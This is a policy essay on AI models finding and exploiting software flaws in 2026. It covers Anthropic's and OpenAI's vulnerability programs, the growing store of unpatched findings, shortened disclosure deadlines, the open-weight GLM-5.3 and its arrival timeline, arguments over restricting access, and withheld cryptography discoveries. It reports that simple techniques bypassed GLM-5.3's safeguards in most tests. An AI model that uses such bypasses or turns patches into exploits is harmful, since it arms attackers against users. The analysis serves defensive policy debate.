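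*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, Anthropic's attempt to avoid the wait for outside review. It sends unreviewed bug reports to open-source projects that ask for them, leaving the maintainers to check them. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

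Companies that own the code they scan have fixed flaws faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security in a public test, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The scans ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to ownership, since a company can order its own programmers to make a repair, while an open-source project usually depends on volunteers. These customers made a larger number of visible repairs than had resulted from using Mythos Preview on open-source projects.

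OpenAI's disclosures follow a similar pattern. In June, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Daybreak's early results included 24 exploits for gaining greater privileges in the Linux kernel and a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. By August, besides the more than 400 operating-system flaws, OpenAI had found at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system and three critical ones in a popular database. It said that Google had fixed the Chrome flaw and that it was still working with partners to disclose and fix the rest, but it did not say how many patches were complete.

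GPT-6 Cyber's 948 Linux exploits likewise show skill at exploiting flaws, but they don't show how many machines are safer. OpenAI recognises this problem. In June, it shifted the emphasis of Daybreak from finding flaws to automating the whole repair process, and started Patch the Planet, in which security engineers check findings and help maintainers write patches and tests.

#### A dispute over the count

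VulnCheck's figures are even worse, with only 217 fixes by November and 15 of those since early September. They come from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, and the dashboard shows much higher totals. Garrity's own September article gave the dashboard's count as 421, so by that measure maintainers patched another 208 flaws in two months. The reason for the mismatch is unclear, but the dashboard's total is probably closer to the truth, since VulnCheck had itself found more than twice as many CVEs as the ledger had fixes.

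The number of duplicates among Anthropic's findings jumped from two to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump mostly reflects repeated entries in its records. VulnCheck, however, treats it as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Better evidence for that concern is the 18 findings that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.

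### From published repair to working exploit

A patch protects users only after they install it, and publishing it can help attackers. Firefox is open source, so its developers' changes are visible before the next version reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested whether an AI model could take advantage of this delay. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned such patches into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

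An attacker with GLM-5.3 does not need to match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, because each repair that a Glasswing partner publishes in open code can reveal one. The partner can reduce the time attackers have to exploit the flaw by releasing updates faster, but a clinic that installs updates once a month remains exposed for weeks. In June, CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* cited a joint report in which three security organisations expected, for similar reasons, that attackers with AI would overwhelm many defenders in the near term.

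### A store of unrepaired flaws

Finding flaws faster than maintainers fix them leaves a growing number that only a few people know about. By November, reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 to maintainers after review. Up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws were therefore still waiting to be reported, though that number includes some duplicates and some that Anthropic may have reported directly. Maintainers had received another 4,458 but had not patched them.

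This collection is worth stealing even if a thief can't get the model. Anthropic's record of a finding includes its location in the code and the steps for reproducing it. A thief could use the records without expensive servers or skill at prompting a model, and could sell them one at a time. The collection covers hundreds of projects, whereas EternalBlue, the exploit the NSA lost control of, targeted one set of Windows flaws.

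For each unreported finding, Anthropic's public ledger shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full record. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but anyone who later sees the full record can check that it matches. Anthropic still holds the full records, and parts of them are at six review firms and in the inboxes of maintainers at 680 projects. A volunteer maintainer's email account may be the easiest of these to break into, although the thief would get only that project's flaws.

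Anthropic could keep its store of unpatched flaws small by scanning only as fast as maintainers can patch. However, the undiscovered flaws would still be in the software, and someone else's model might find them. Whether it is better to know about a flaw that nobody can fix soon depends on how likely someone else is to find it, compared with how likely it is to leak.

#### The PHP flaws of October 2026

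On October 21, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web. News of the flaws spread before the fixes were available, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out the details first. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their websites.

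By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, SC Media UK reported, but there was no sign of mass exploitation. The PHP developers had to handle two flaws. If a thief published several hundred flaws from a store like Anthropic's on the same day, maintainers would have to fix them all at once, and website owners could hardly shut down every affected service while they waited.

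Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, places the PHP flaws in a wave of disclosures known as "Black October". Emergency responders were under strain, but Lambert saw their workload as a sign that the system was working, because more people and money were going into repairs. He expects the number of known flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. The lack of mass attacks supports his calmer view, at least for PHP, but that outcome depended on developers who could issue an emergency release, which many small projects cannot do.

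#### Less time to keep a secret

On November 16, Anthropic cut the 90 days it gives maintainers before publishing a flaw to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others. The new limits, set out in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), apply to flaws reported from January 1, 2027. Anthropic says the 90-day custom dates from a time when two people rarely found the same flaw independently. It now sees this happen more often, because when one model can find a flaw, others increasingly can too.

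A shorter deadline reduces the store of flaws faster and puts pressure on companies that have been slow to act. However, it is harder on overworked volunteers, and if the deadline passes without a fix, Anthropic's own disclosure will reveal the flaw to attackers. Anthropic promises to include a suggested patch where it can and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project many reports. It also allows more time for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure. Some reported flaws are already overdue under the old 90-day rule, and their maintainers get 30 more days before publication.

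### How soon others caught up

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Z.ai announced a similar model, GLM-5.3, on August 14, 73 days after that estimate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. If Z.ai kept to that schedule, defenders had Mythos Preview for less than five months before anyone could download a rival model.

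Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), confirmed that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but the US government's CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

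Anthropic's estimate was about many companies, so one model arriving early does not refute it. But the first model that anyone can download matters more to defenders than how many follow. The forecast would have encouraged a maintainer to plan for at least six months, but the maintainer had less than three.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier differ. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several tests and places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The gap is smaller across all abilities: Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days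 behind.

If these lags persist, people could download a model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber between early February and early June 2027. A restricted model thus gives defenders a lead of a few months, after which they need a newer one to stay ahead. A permanent advantage would have to come from more secure software. Anthropic hopes that models will catch flaws before programs ship and help rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which rule out many of the errors that attackers exploit. These improvements still protect software when attackers get better models, but rewriting a large program is far more work than patching it.

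### The case for wide release

OpenAI argues that attackers will get strong models whatever careful developers do, so trusted defenders everywhere should have them first. It wants many users to have access, but it still checks and approves applicants rather than offering the models for public download. GLM-5.3 has strengthened this argument because criminals can now use a capable model without approval, while a small security firm may wait weeks for approval to use a better one.

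Wide access also helps protect software that Glasswing's partners will never examine. A factory's control program or a city's tax system may exist in only one place, and its owner is best able to repair it. The Claude Security results suggest that owners with a good model make repairs quickly. Anthropic itself expects hundreds of thousands of defenders to need such tools, so a program for 200 can only be a beginning. Defenders who start late would also have to learn to use the tools while under attack.

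Open-source projects are slow to fix flaws, which weakens part of the case for wide access. If a thousand more companies scan the same popular library, its maintainers will mostly receive reports they already have. Wide access helps most where the new users can fix what they find or will do some of the maintainers' work.

### The case for narrow release

Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. Without such safeguards, a wide release would give attackers and defenders the same ability on the same day. A narrow release gives defenders a head start, which they need because they are slower. An attacker could use a flaw within hours, while a defender would still have to write a patch and persuade users to install it. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only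 one that works.

Restricted access also limits the harm from mistakes. A developer can watch a few dozen customers closely, learn how they use the model and improve the filters before admitting more. Model leaks have been rare so far, but a developer with hundreds of customers should still expect some. Anthropic never proposed to restrict access permanently, and it widened access in stages from June.

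Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to its latest frontier model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company has delayed the model by six weeks to develop new protections against unauthorised hacking, and may wait longer if they are not good enough by January. Six weeks is useful for improving filters but does little to reduce a backlog that would take years to clear, and Anthropic's competitors need not wait.

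The two sides disagree less over whether to widen access eventually than over how much protection a developer needs first. Narrow release made sense for Mythos Preview in April, when criminals had nothing comparable and safeguards were weak. Once GLM-5.3 was free to download, withholding an equally capable model from competent defenders provided very little protection. The case for restricting access still applies to models well ahead of anything publicly available, such as GPT-6 Cyber, for as long as they stay ahead.

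### Withholding a discovery instead of a model

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

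The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

Withholding the attack method hinders defenders less when the flaw is in older cryptography than when it is in ordinary software. The maintainer of wolfSSL could not have repaired the certificate flaw without knowing where it was, but a bank can move to post-quantum cryptography without knowing what is wrong with the old kind, because the replacement already exists. However, the bank may have to change thousands of systems, some of them run by suppliers, so the method must stay secret for much longer than the few weeks a patch requires.

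A mathematical idea is also harder to guard than a model. It may fit on a few pages, and someone who understands it can remember it without a copy. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks. Those measures do not cover a competitor's model, and two companies have already found such weaknesses independently.

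The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no such pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed any slowdown in research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

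Goldwasser's objection is convincing about research. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped looking, they would not learn which other algorithms are weak, while a less cautious laboratory could continue. The objection does not imply that they should publish the attack now, and Goldwasser does not ask them to. The companies could instead let a wider group of independent cryptographers examine it in confidence so that banks and other users learn which systems to replace first, though this would add some risk of a leak.
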